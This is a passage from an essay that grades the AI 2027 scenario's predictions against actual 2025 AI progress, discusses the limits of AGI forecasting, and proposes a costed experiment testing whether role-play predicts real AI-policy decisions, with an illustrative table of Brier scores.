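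The 65% combines very different results. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on a coding test, SWE-bench Verified, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also predicted that a leading company would be worth $500 billion by June 2025, and OpenAI reached that valuation in October.

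The result also depends on how the graders combined the measures. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category to keep these from dominating. This gave a result of 58% to 66%, depending on the type of average. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Their reason for grouping is sensible, but someone who preferred equal weighting could honestly report that AI 2027 was nearly on schedule.

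Part of the grade reflects changes in the authors' opinions. One prediction concerned how much AI speeds up research on AI software, which nobody can measure well. After AI 2027 came out, METR published an experiment in which AI tools made experienced programmers slower, and the authors lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of the year was therefore about the same as their old estimate for its beginning, which looks like almost no progress. One of the graders explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that the low score came mostly from this revision. The grader added that revenue had since moved further ahead of the scenario.

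Another score depends on which version of the prediction is used. METR measures the length of coding tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, progress was at 104% of the pace predicted by the authors' central model, but 66% of the pace in a graph they had published that contained an error.

Checking the 15 numbers tests how well the authors extended trends and judged where AI was heading, because none of the numbers came from watching players negotiate. The exercises that informed the scenario may have influenced a few of the numbers indirectly.

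People can make similar errors without a scenario. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of forecasts for that year. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, the respondents expected a score of 88% on the same coding test by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half.

The most relevant part of the grading for the exercises is the race between companies. AI 2027 put the leading company's rivals three to nine months behind, which was too far. A company with a nine-month lead can more easily pause without being overtaken than one with a lead of a few weeks. Lifland and Kokotajlo rated most of the scenario's other descriptive predictions as on pace, but they admit that one group was easy to get right because it was already true when they published.

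### The gaps in forecasting AGI

Other methods of forecasting AGI are also largely untested. Sarma and colleagues reviewed expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and trend extrapolation. They mention scenarios and simulations as possible complements but don't assess how accurate wargames are.

One major complaint about forecasts of when AGI will arrive is that nobody can score them until it does. Small teams built the most influential forecasting models, and independent researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce their results. The wording of a question can also affect a forecast more than the evidence does. In one survey, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

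Success at short-term forecasting may not carry over to AGI either. Sarma and colleagues cite a tournament in which skilled forecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of discussion. Similarly, if a role-play correctly predicted the outcome of Larkfield's meeting, that would be good evidence that role-play can predict similar meetings, but not that it can predict the arrival of superintelligence.

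Language models drafted most of the review's text. Its human authors say they checked every citation and corrected errors, including references to nonexistent papers. Readers can easily verify its central point without trusting the models' text, because AGI hasn't arrived and nobody has scored a forecast of its date.

Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments about AI milestones six to 24 months away. They also want more conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a different policy. Exercise organisers could ask players to predict real decisions in that period, then publish the predictions before anyone knows the outcomes.

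### A test of role-play on AI decisions

Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether role-play predicts decisions about AI. Green called for more tests on unresolved conflicts, and many of these now involve AI, including lawsuits over training data, disputes about new data centres and negotiations over safety rules. About 40 conflicts would probably be enough to detect an advantage as large as the one Green found. Someone with no stake in role-play should choose them, and they shouldn't all depend on the same election or court ruling.

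For each dispute, experts would write a short description and a list of possible decisions, including "something else". For the US–China talks, the other options might be a meeting by the end of November, a later meeting or a cancellation. The researchers should also write down how they will settle unclear cases, since Green's studies included several.

The researchers would then randomly assign volunteers either to act out the dispute in groups or to read about it and forecast alone. If volunteers chose for themselves, those who picked role-play might know more about negotiation. Everyone would get the same facts and forecast in the same few days. A third set of groups could discuss the dispute without roles, to test whether any benefit comes from acting or just from talking for an hour.

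The share of role-playing groups that reach each decision would be the role-play forecast, and the readers' average probabilities would be the forecast from unaided judgement. The researchers would also post the question on a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, which combines predictions from many people, and save its forecast at the same time. Players and readers should not see the platform's forecast.

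The table uses invented forecasts for Larkfield's meeting. The last two rows give the Brier score each forecast would get, on a scale from 0 to 2 (lower is better).

| | Role-play | Readers | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release on schedule | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Approved customers only | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| Wait for the tests | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Something else, including a court case | 10% | 20% | 10% |
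| Score if Larkfield sells only to approved customers | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Score if Larkfield waits | 1.02 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

Role-play gets the best score if the groups' most common decision happens and the worst if Larkfield waits, so the researchers would need to average the scores over all 40 disputes. They would also need enough groups for each dispute. If the true split between decisions were 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, random variation from using only ten groups would worsen the average score by about 0.06. With five groups, it would worsen the score by about 0.12.

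With ten groups of four people for each dispute, the test would need 1,600 hours of play. At $25 an hour, paying the players would cost $40,000. Writing the descriptions might take another 1,600 hours, based on Green's estimate of 40 hours each, and would probably cost more than paying the players.

The comparison with Metaculus matters most to anyone deciding whether to pay for a role-play. If role-players did better than readers but worse than Metaculus, a company could save money by posting its question there instead. If they did better than both, the researchers could repeat the test with decisions 6, 12 and 24 months away to see how quickly the advantage disappears.
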